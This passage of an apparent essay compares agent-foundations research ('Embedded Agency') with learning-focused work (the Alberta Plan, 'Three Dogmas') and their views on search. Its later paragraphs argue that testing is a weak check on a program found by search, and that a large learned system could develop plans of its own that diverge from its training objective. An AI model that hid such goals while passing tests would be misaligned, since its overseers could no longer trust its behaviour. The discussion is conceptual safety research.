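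"Embedded Agency" argues that puzzles like the $5 and $10 problem show that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, and that developers who still have those concepts when they build very capable systems will be in a bad position. The practical hope is indirect. Better concepts would let developers analyse a system's internal workings and have grounds for confidence in what it will do later.

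Most big world researchers want a theory that helps them build and test learning algorithms. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* aims to create long-lived agents as well as understand them, and Lewandowski and colleagues turn their definition of an embedded agent into a test that an algorithm can pass or fail. Researchers with this goal can reasonably leave out copies and self-modification as long as the resulting algorithms work. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues are closer to the theorist. They complain that AI systems have outpaced the scientific theories meant to explain them, and hope to find general laws that govern agents, if such laws exist.

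The difference in purpose leads to a disagreement over search. Sutton favours search and learning, as he did in *The Bitter Lesson*, while Demski and Garrabrant want better concepts partly so that developers can rely less on brute-force search or trial and error. Testing is a poor safeguard against a program found by search that nobody understands. If such a program has output only 1s so far, the number of 1s someone would have to see before trusting it never to output 0 grows, in the worst case, faster with the program's length than any computable function.

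Abel and colleagues treat learning as a search through a set of possible behaviours, so an agent that never stops learning is always searching. Each update may produce a program that nobody has tested, so good behaviour last month is weaker evidence about next month than it would be for an agent that had stopped learning. The danger of a program with plans of its own is probably slight in a network of a few thousand weights, which has little room for one, but Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion weights. Demski and Garrabrant accept that search can produce intelligence without anyone understanding how, since evolution produced human brains that way. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to want many other things.
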